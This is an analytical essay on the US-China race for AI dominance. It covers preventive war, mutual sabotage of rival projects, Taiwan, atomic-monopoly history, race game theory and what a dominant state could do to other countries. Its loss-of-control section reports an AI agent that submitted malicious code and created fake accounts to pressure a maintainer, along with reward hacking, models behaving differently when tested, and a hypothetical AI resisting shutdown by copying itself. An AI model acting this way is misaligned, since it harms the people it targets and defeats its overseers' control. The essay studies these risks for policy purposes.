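Better security would not solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the American project's results, China keeps up and the United States gains little. Security good enough to stop them would give China more reason to attack. Protecting the secrets might also mean concentrating the work in a few places, where it would be easier to destroy.

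This argument works best against people like Aschenbrenner, who expect a DSA and think China will soon expect one too, and less well against people who think a DSA is merely possible. If the American and Chinese governments both put the chance at 10%, each might spend heavily on AI as a precaution, but neither would have a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also have to explain why a state concerned with its survival would attack a nuclear power. They suggest it might expect to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly turned to military conflict, though the players did not face the consequences of a real war.

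Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that neither raced, and races only because it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These last two numbers are reversed in the paper's table, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

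The conclusion depends on winning being worth much less than mutual restraint. If a government thinks winning alone is worth 12, racing is its best choice whatever the other side does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of an American lead often think winning would be better than a stalemate with China. They would have to be persuaded that victory itself is dangerous, because the winner might lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

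### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They could spy on the project first, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its computers, and finally bomb its data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that the AI powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make the threat clearer and more stable.

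*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that this expectation will lead China to act to sabotage the American project. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have only a 34% chance.

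One difficulty is detecting dangerous AI projects. Satellites can detect a missile launch within seconds and can spot a data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are running a chatbot or designing a more powerful AI system. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to make that kind of judgement, and a hostile intelligence service would have to make it without the developer's cooperation. It might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one until it was too late.

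It is also unclear what should count as a bid for dominance. Nuclear powers can recognise an invasion or a missile attack, but AI companies are already using AI to speed up their research, openly and for commercial reasons. If that is the red line, the leading companies have already crossed it without being attacked. If the red line is fully automated research, a rival may have only weeks to notice and respond. The leader could also approach any line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

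Escalation is the most serious problem. Under nuclear deterrence, countries threaten to retaliate after an attack, so when it works, nobody attacks anyone. Under MAIM, a country threatens to attack a rival that has not attacked anyone, and it may have to repeat the attack whenever the rival's project recovers. Suppose that a DSA is certain and that sabotage only delays it by five years, during which the rival keeps half the prize. In the example, those years are worth about 2 units, so the attack is worthwhile only if the attacker loses less than about 1 unit by making it, compared with 4 for an attack that stops the project permanently. A delay of only two years would not justify any attack. Five years might justify a secret cyberattack, but probably not bombing American or Chinese territory.

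Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. Others worry that governments might take the idea seriously. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM a compelling proposal that started a necessary debate, but objects to a world where great powers enforce AI controls by threatening to attack each other. It recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead.

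Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence about what China or the United States would dare to do to each other.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have studied the question most directly, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They consider three scenarios and judge that the probability of war is low in all of them. Whether a state launches a preventive attack depends on how large and fast a shift in power its leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether they think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The danger is greatest if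 leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage that others cannot soon copy, according to the final version of the study, as quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

Advocates of racing want governments to hold these same beliefs. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may make a preventive attack more likely, but saying nothing will leave them unprepared. Advisers could tell leaders about the uncertainty as well as the potential, since in the example a leader who thinks a DSA has a one-in-five chance will accept far less risk than one who thinks it is certain.

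RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which looks at past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong. The same uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to avoid a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, a conclusion they keep in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The example suggests one reason. A state that already had AGI might have an 80% chance of winning a war, so fighting would be worth 8 minus its cost. If the state let its rival catch up, it could get at most 1 this year and a half share after that, for a total of 5.5.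 War would be the better option if it cost less than 2.5, and better weapons might keep the cost down. Winning the AI race might therefore strongly tempt the winner to fight, especially if its lead was temporary.

To remain dominant, a state would have to stop others from catching up. If export controls and diplomacy failed, it would have to choose between using force and accepting a rival. The argument that a dominant state would keep the peace therefore depends partly on which it would choose.

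Some American analysts already want Washington to think about using force to stop China from developing AGI. In an August 2026 report, CNAS recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. At an event the next month, Jacob Stokes, the report's author and a former White House official, said government agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. He acknowledged that strikes could lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea "the height of recklessness" in a South China Morning Post article that the blog *Quick Luddite Notes* quotes.

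Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, responded that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), he wanted China to retaliate against American bases in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States, and to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. He said his aim was to deter an attack.

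Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, and planning for a strike is very different from ordering one. An exercise might persuade officials that strikes are a bad idea. But the exchange between Stokes and Hu is a reason to doubt that an attack on a data centre would stay limited, since people in the target country might see it as the start of a larger war.

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that AI will cause a preventive war. Leaders have never seen a superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

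Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence may not protect anyone for long. In January 2025, Rong and Hu Xiaofeng were already warning Chinese officers about a surprise attack with AGI, and Trump now says that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and his co-authors think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves at great speed. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic falls far short of that, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are also less likely to take precautions against losing control of it.

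Governments have also taken great risks to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and one in two. The missiles would have strengthened the Soviet Union without giving it anything like a DSA. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and he chose a blockade over the air strikes that several advisers wanted. A president worried about Chinese AI would have less certain evidence and no obvious equivalent of a blockade.

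A war could also start without anyone planning a preventive attack. In a 1995 article, Fearon argued that war can occur because each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Rendall and colleagues think the two sides are likely to disagree about who is stronger because AI capabilities are so hard to measure. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its weapons. Both governments could then refuse to compromise because each expected to win.

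A rival has less reason to attack if the attack is less likely to work. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development across many well-protected data centres so that a few strikes cannot stop it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

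This advice conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres remain easy to sabotage. Protection makes a single strike less tempting, but it also helps a state seeking a DSA to finish its project. New data centres also take years to build, and a rival might attack before they are ready. Resilience is safest if both sides have it and neither is close to a DSA. If one side is about to gain a DSA, protecting its data centres may force the other to choose between a much larger attack and surrender.

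### Taiwan

War between the United States and China is most likely to start over Taiwan, whatever happens in AI. The Chinese government claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether it would defend the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to lead to war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

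A blockade of Taiwan would let China slow an American AI project without attacking American territory. American companies depend on chips from TSMC, while export controls already prevent Chinese companies from buying the best ones. Halting TSMC's production would therefore damage the American lead more than it would damage Chinese AI. Stricter controls leave China with less to lose in AI if TSMC's factories stop working. China would still suffer badly in other ways, since its electronics industry uses many ordinary Taiwanese chips and a war would disrupt its trade with most of the world.

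Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would probably not give China the lead in AI. The fighting might destroy the factories, and any that survived would still need spare parts, software and engineers from ASML and other foreign suppliers, which would stop cooperating.

A blockade would also work slowly. It would keep new chips from reaching American data centres, but the chips already there would keep running. Losing Taiwan could delay superintelligence a great deal if it requires several more years of building, but a blockade would come too late if AI systems can improve themselves within months on existing chips. Taiwan is most useful as a target when AI progress is gradual, which is also when a DSA is least likely and China has the least reason to take the risk.

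AI could affect the timing of a war over Taiwan in another way. If Chinese leaders expected AI to give the United States much better drones and missile defences within five years, they might decide to invade before those weapons arrived. If they expected China to gain the advantage in drones because of its larger factories, they would do better to wait. There is no public evidence that AI has changed Beijing's plans.

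TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, although it still makes its most advanced ones in Taiwan. As American production grows, a blockade of Taiwan will do less damage to American AI. Some people in Taiwan worry that this growth will also give the United States less reason to defend them.

### The American atomic monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical test of whether a state will start a war to preserve a temporary lead in a revolutionary weapon. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build the bomb.

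Some prominent people wanted the United States to use or threaten force before that happened. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the bomb, favoured an early attack. Even after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed in August 1950 that the United States be willing to start a war to compel peace. The White House disowned his speech. A few days later the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic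 sites in a week, and the Air Force suspended him.

In practice, the United States could not be sure of winning a preventive war quickly. It had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble each one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not force the Soviet Union to surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

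American leaders also had moral objections. NSC-68, a secret policy review from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It is hard to tell how much these objections mattered, because the military case was also weak, and the Harmon committee had not promised a quick victory.

The monopoly did not give the United States much power to coerce the Soviet Union in peacetime either. Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan and tightened his hold on Eastern Europe. In June 1948 Soviet forces blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. In July Truman sent B-29s to Britain. They were the same type of bomber that had bombed Hiroshima, but these planes could not carry atomic weapons. Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months and ended it only after an American and British airlift had supplied the city through the winter. Fear of the bomb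 may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes or invading Western Europe, but nobody knows whether he would otherwise have done either.

This history supports Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is unlikely, and it gives reason to doubt that a state with a new weapon can dictate terms. But a DSA would be a much greater advantage than a few dozen bombs that took days to assemble. By definition, its holder could win the war that Harmon's officers thought could not be won with atomic bombs. The United States expected a Soviet bomb to make the two countries more equal, not to put the United States at Stalin's mercy. A state that expected its rival to gain a DSA would have far more to fear from waiting.

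Other differences make war less likely now. China can destroy American cities, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1948, so a preventive war would do the United States far more harm than it would have then, unless AI had first made it possible to disarm China. There are also less drastic ways to attack. Truman could not have secretly sabotaged the Soviet bomb project through a computer network. Today, a leader who would never start a war might still approve a cyberattack that led to one.

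The American government also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Truman therefore never had to decide whether to attack just before the monopoly ended, when the argument for attacking would have been strongest.

Later presidents did face that decision over China. In 1963 the Kennedy administration saw that China was getting close to a bomb and asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would consider joint action, but he showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on the Chinese sites, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Israel, by contrast, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when neither country could retaliate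 with nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that governments are much more willing to make preventive strikes on weak countries than on strong ones. No nuclear power has yet expected to lose its deterrent for good, so these cases don't show what one would do in that position.

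## Does racing for dominance make loss of control over AI more likely?

A state could win the race without a war and still not control the AI it had built. Developers cannot yet guarantee that superintelligence would do what its owners want, and a race could leave them less time to learn how.

The assumptions behind the race imply a greater risk of losing control of AI. As Katzke and Futerman point out, AI that could overpower another superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. They also think that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with slower progress. Developers are also most likely to lose control of AI when it improves very fast.

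### Why the winner might not control its AI

Developers shape a modern AI model's aims through training, rather than writing them line by line like ordinary software. They have the model attempt a huge number of tasks, score the results, and use an automatic procedure to adjust billions of numbers inside the model so that it scores better. They can see what the model does but usually not why. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making such a system pursue the aims its developers intend.

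Sometimes the score does not measure what the developers want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program never finished the race. It circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and scored more than human players even though its boat crashed and caught fire. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a much more capable system might seize control of the scoring mechanism and would then have a reason to stop people from taking back control.

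A system can also score well in training while learning the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The error had not shown in training because reaching the end always meant collecting the coin. A superintelligent system could likewise pass its developers' tests, then pursue a goal they didn't intend once it was running a country's factories or weapons. Testing may not reveal this, because the best current models can often distinguish tests from real use and sometimes behave differently when tested.

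A wrong goal is most dangerous in a system that can resist correction. More money and computing power help with almost any goal, and a system cannot achieve anything once people switch it off. Rendall and colleagues therefore think a misaligned superintelligence would have a strong reason to avoid shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or persuading people to leave it running. It would not need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this.

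People could also lose control without any AI system disobeying them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies handing one decision after another to AI because competitors that do so work faster. Eventually, nobody could switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or leaving the country undefended. Competition causes this kind of loss of control directly, even if developers solve the alignment problem.

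Nobody knows how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They were guessing about systems that did not exist, and power-seeking AI might be weak enough for people to contain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that it is hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

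### The incidents of 2026

AI agents already break rules their developers want them to follow. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave one of Anthropic's models a hacking test. According to the institute's October report, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

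Rendall and colleagues cite this case as evidence that AI systems "knowingly violate rules designed to constrain them". They also cite the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which Amodei gave as a reason to slow down. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will follow a rule just because it understands the rule.

These cases are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The institute had switched off the model's hacking safeguards and given it internet access. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task may also have no lasting plan to gain power. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, which might mean Anthropic's training is improving. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they think the situation is real.

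The incidents also do not show that competition makes AI less safe, because a laboratory with no competitors could have had the same failures. The claim that competition reduces safety rests mainly on arguments about time and incentives.

### How a race takes time away from safety

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI system a developer has built with the most capable one it could handle safely at that time. The developer is safe as long as the system it has built doesn't exceed that limit. Tests can show that it is about to do so, but they are useful only if the developer can stop. Racing makes stopping harder, so it reduces the value of the safety research that is supposed to make the race acceptable.

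Racing also leaves less time for that research. If it doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use it for safety work, before a more dangerous one replaces it.

Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs advanced models, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. They are right that much of this research was impossible ten years ago. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare how much safety researchers learn at each level of AI capability. A faster race reduces that amount, even if it increases how much they learn each year. A racing developer could make up for the lost time by giving its safety researchers twice as many chips, but it would be under pressure to use those chips to improve its models instead.

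Legislatures need time to debate laws, and rival governments need time to agree on how to check each other's treaty promises. More chips would not help much with either. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to judge what a laboratory is doing.

### A model of careless competition

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out when competitors would skimp on safety. In their game, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

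A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *μ* is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

If two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. A team that reduced its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of finishing first from 50% to about 55%. But its AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so its chance of winning safely would fall to about 49%.

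If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.5 would probably lose if it were careful, so it accepts a 75% risk of disaster. A team with a capability of 1.5 accepts a 25% risk. The more capable team always wins, and the overall risk of disaster is 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose *e* is 1, the leader has a capability of 1.2 and its rival has 1.0. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, because if it were more careful, its rival could overtake it by taking no precautions. The leader's AI then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. The risk averages 42% across all possible leads.

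| Teams, enmity and *μ* | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

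Information raises the danger because it lets a team see when cutting corners is worthwhile. A team that knows nothing has to weigh the extra risk against an average chance of winning, while a leader with a close rival knows that it would lose the race by being cautious. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the fifth row, the risk is lower if teams know every team's capability than if each knows only its own.

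Governments may still have reason to inspect each other's AI projects. The game covers only information about capability, but an inspector could also confirm that a rival was taking precautions, which might persuade the other side to take them too. The game does not include this possibility because its teams cannot make agreements.

The game also treats capability as a matter of luck, although governments race largely by spending money to increase it. If only one side spends more, its lead grows and it can be safer without falling behind. If both spend more, they may end up as close as before, with more powerful AI.

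### Would governments race anyway?

In their RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the decision to speed up as a game between two countries. Each chooses a normal pace or a faster one with fewer precautions. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If only one country speeds up, the slower one finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country speeds up, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

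A country that speeds up alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain is 2. If *c* is 1, each country gets 6 when neither speeds up and 5 when both do, but a country that speeds up alone gets 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both speed up although both would be better off if neither did.

If *c* is 3, the two countries face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Speeding up alone brings only 5, so neither country has a reason to start. But if one does, the other gets 3 by joining it and only 1 by holding back.

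The advice to join a race that has already begun depends on two assumptions. The first, which the researchers list as a limitation of their game, is that two racing countries create no more risk than one. If the second racer added more than 2 units of expected harm, it would do better to hold back. The second assumption is that both countries suffer the full harm even if the careful one wins. In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful winner can prevent the disaster.

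Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds and ends when someone builds AGI. In the example with *c* = 1, suppose each country sticks to one pace until then. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least 0.11 units more per round at the normal pace than it would by being the only one to speed up. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 1 unit more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, and it may already be hard if faster developers earn more money. Root (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finding that risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

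Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in a country's own interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

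But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race, unless its own restraint made the rival less likely to race. If the rival is 90% likely to race when the government races, holding back is better only if it lowers that chance below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that restraint would influence rivals, and they want governments to use agreements and perhaps deterrence as well. Their argument is strongest if China is not yet racing.

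### How much risk would a government accept?

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project. When some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, he set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit.

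Their warning is a prediction, and no government has announced that it would accept such a risk. But the game by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a government could accept one without being extremely hostile to its rival. A government with an enmity of 0.1 considers losing to its rival only a tenth as bad as an AI disaster. If racing guaranteed that it would win, and the rival's AI would otherwise be safe, it would still accept up to a 10% risk of disaster. If it thought the rival's AI had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, it would accept up to 28%. Telling officials that China would be less careful can therefore make them willing to accept more risk.

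Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implies an enmity above 1. They also point out that the overall risk grows when several powers take such risks. If three countries each took an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 27%.

### Would a leader use its lead for safety?

People who want a large American lead can answer many of these worries by arguing that a country far enough ahead can slow down without losing its lead. The 2013 game supports this argument, since a leader in it with a big enough known advantage takes every precaution. But the game assumes that leaders will be careful whenever their lead allows it, and the historical evidence for that is mixed.

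OpenAI had a clear lead when it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it spent about six months making the model safer before releasing it. In 2023 it created a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured. It dissolved the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI never kept the promise. OpenAI had closer competitors by 2024, so this history fits the view that a lead makes caution easier.

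The Manhattan Project fits that view less well. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the bomb now had other uses.

Anthropic's behaviour is a more recent test. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would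 lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post on the same day. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had become dangerous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the promised safeguards alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable foreign intelligence services. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

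Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic still promises to try to follow stricter safety recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. TIME reported that it also promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

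Anthropic behaved as advocates of a large lead would expect a company with close competitors to behave. But many of those competitors are American. A one-year lead over China would not make it much easier for Anthropic to pause if OpenAI and Google were only a month behind. Using a national lead for safety would require all the leading American companies to slow down together, either by agreement or because the government made them.

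Competition with China has so far given Washington a reason to avoid such rules. The Trump administration wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Rendall and colleagues observe that the administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors when it opposes regulation, and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Some of the rules it opposes might do little for safety. But the government's attitude also affects companies. Anthropic named the political climate as one of its reasons for dropping the pause.

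Trump already says the United States is far ahead of China. If large leads made governments cautious, he should have been willing to give up some of that lead for safety. Instead, he has given up some of it for money by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. A later president might choose differently, and so might Trump if the danger became clearer.

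## What could a dominant state do to the rest of the world?

If one state wins the AI race without a war and controls its AI, its power over other countries could range from choosing who may use that AI to permanently deciding how everyone lives. Governments can already exercise the mildest of these powers, but the most extreme would require a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and technology that does not exist yet.

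The table gives rough judgements of the smallest lead that would probably be enough for each.

| Use of dominance | Against most countries | Against a nuclear-armed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Set terms of access to AI | Models some months ahead of the free ones | The same, if the rival has nothing to withhold in return |
| Extract payment | Models far ahead of the free ones, or a much stronger military | Models far ahead of the free ones |
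| Spy and persuade at scale | A small lead and services that people use every day | The same, plus ways into closed networks |
| Overthrow governments | Subnuclear dominance, or less | A strategic monopoly, unless a secret plot succeeds |
| Forbid other AI programmes | Subnuclear dominance and intrusive inspections | A strategic monopoly |
| Fix its values permanently | A DSA that lasts | A DSA that lasts |

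### Controlling access to AI

In June 2026 the United States briefly cut the rest of the world off from some of the best AI models. Anthropic had offered Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The order covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans. The government cited national security but had given Anthropic no further explanation by the time it lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later (Zafar, *Anthropic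 Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

The US government did this with a lead of a few months, so a state can control access without anything like a DSA. The order was clumsy because it hurt American customers as well as foreign ones. The interruption was short and did other countries little harm, but a long one could harm them a great deal if their hospitals and ministries had come to rely on the models.

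The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that dependence on American and Chinese AI is turning the United States and China into empires. Much of their essay appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but the best AI models need scarce chips, energy, minerals and capital, which a few companies in these two countries largely control. A foreign government might provide public services through a model it cannot inspect, and a foreign business might build its product on a service whose owner can raise the price overnight. The essay compares this to the British Empire, whose power it attributes less to territory than to coaling stations, telegraph cables, the Suez Canal and London's banks.

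The word "empire" is open to dispute. Ferguson and his co-authors define an empire as a state that rules many peoples without their explicit consent, but a government that buys an AI subscription has consented to the purchase. The Chinese institute that translated the essay also objected that calling China an empire reflects Western ideological bias. Even so, a country that agrees to each purchase can become unable to leave its supplier.

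### Making other countries pay

A leader in AI can charge another country no more than its AI adds over the best alternative. Suppose a country would produce 130 units with the leader's AI, 125 with the best free model and 100 with no AI. The leader can charge at most 5, because at any higher price the country would do better with the free model. If the best free model raised output only to 110, the leader could charge up to 20. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium".

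A state has to threaten people to collect more than that. In the fifth century BC, Athens led an alliance of Greek cities against Persia and collected payments from most of them. When Naxos tried to leave, the Athenians besieged it and forced it back in. Athens needed only a navy much stronger than any one ally's.

A leading state might also grow rich at others' expense without threatening anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that such a state could buy rare minerals and the best sites for power generation before other countries realised their future value. It could also file patents on a huge scale, or use a temporary lead to write international rules in its own favour. Other governments might notice only when it was too late to compete.

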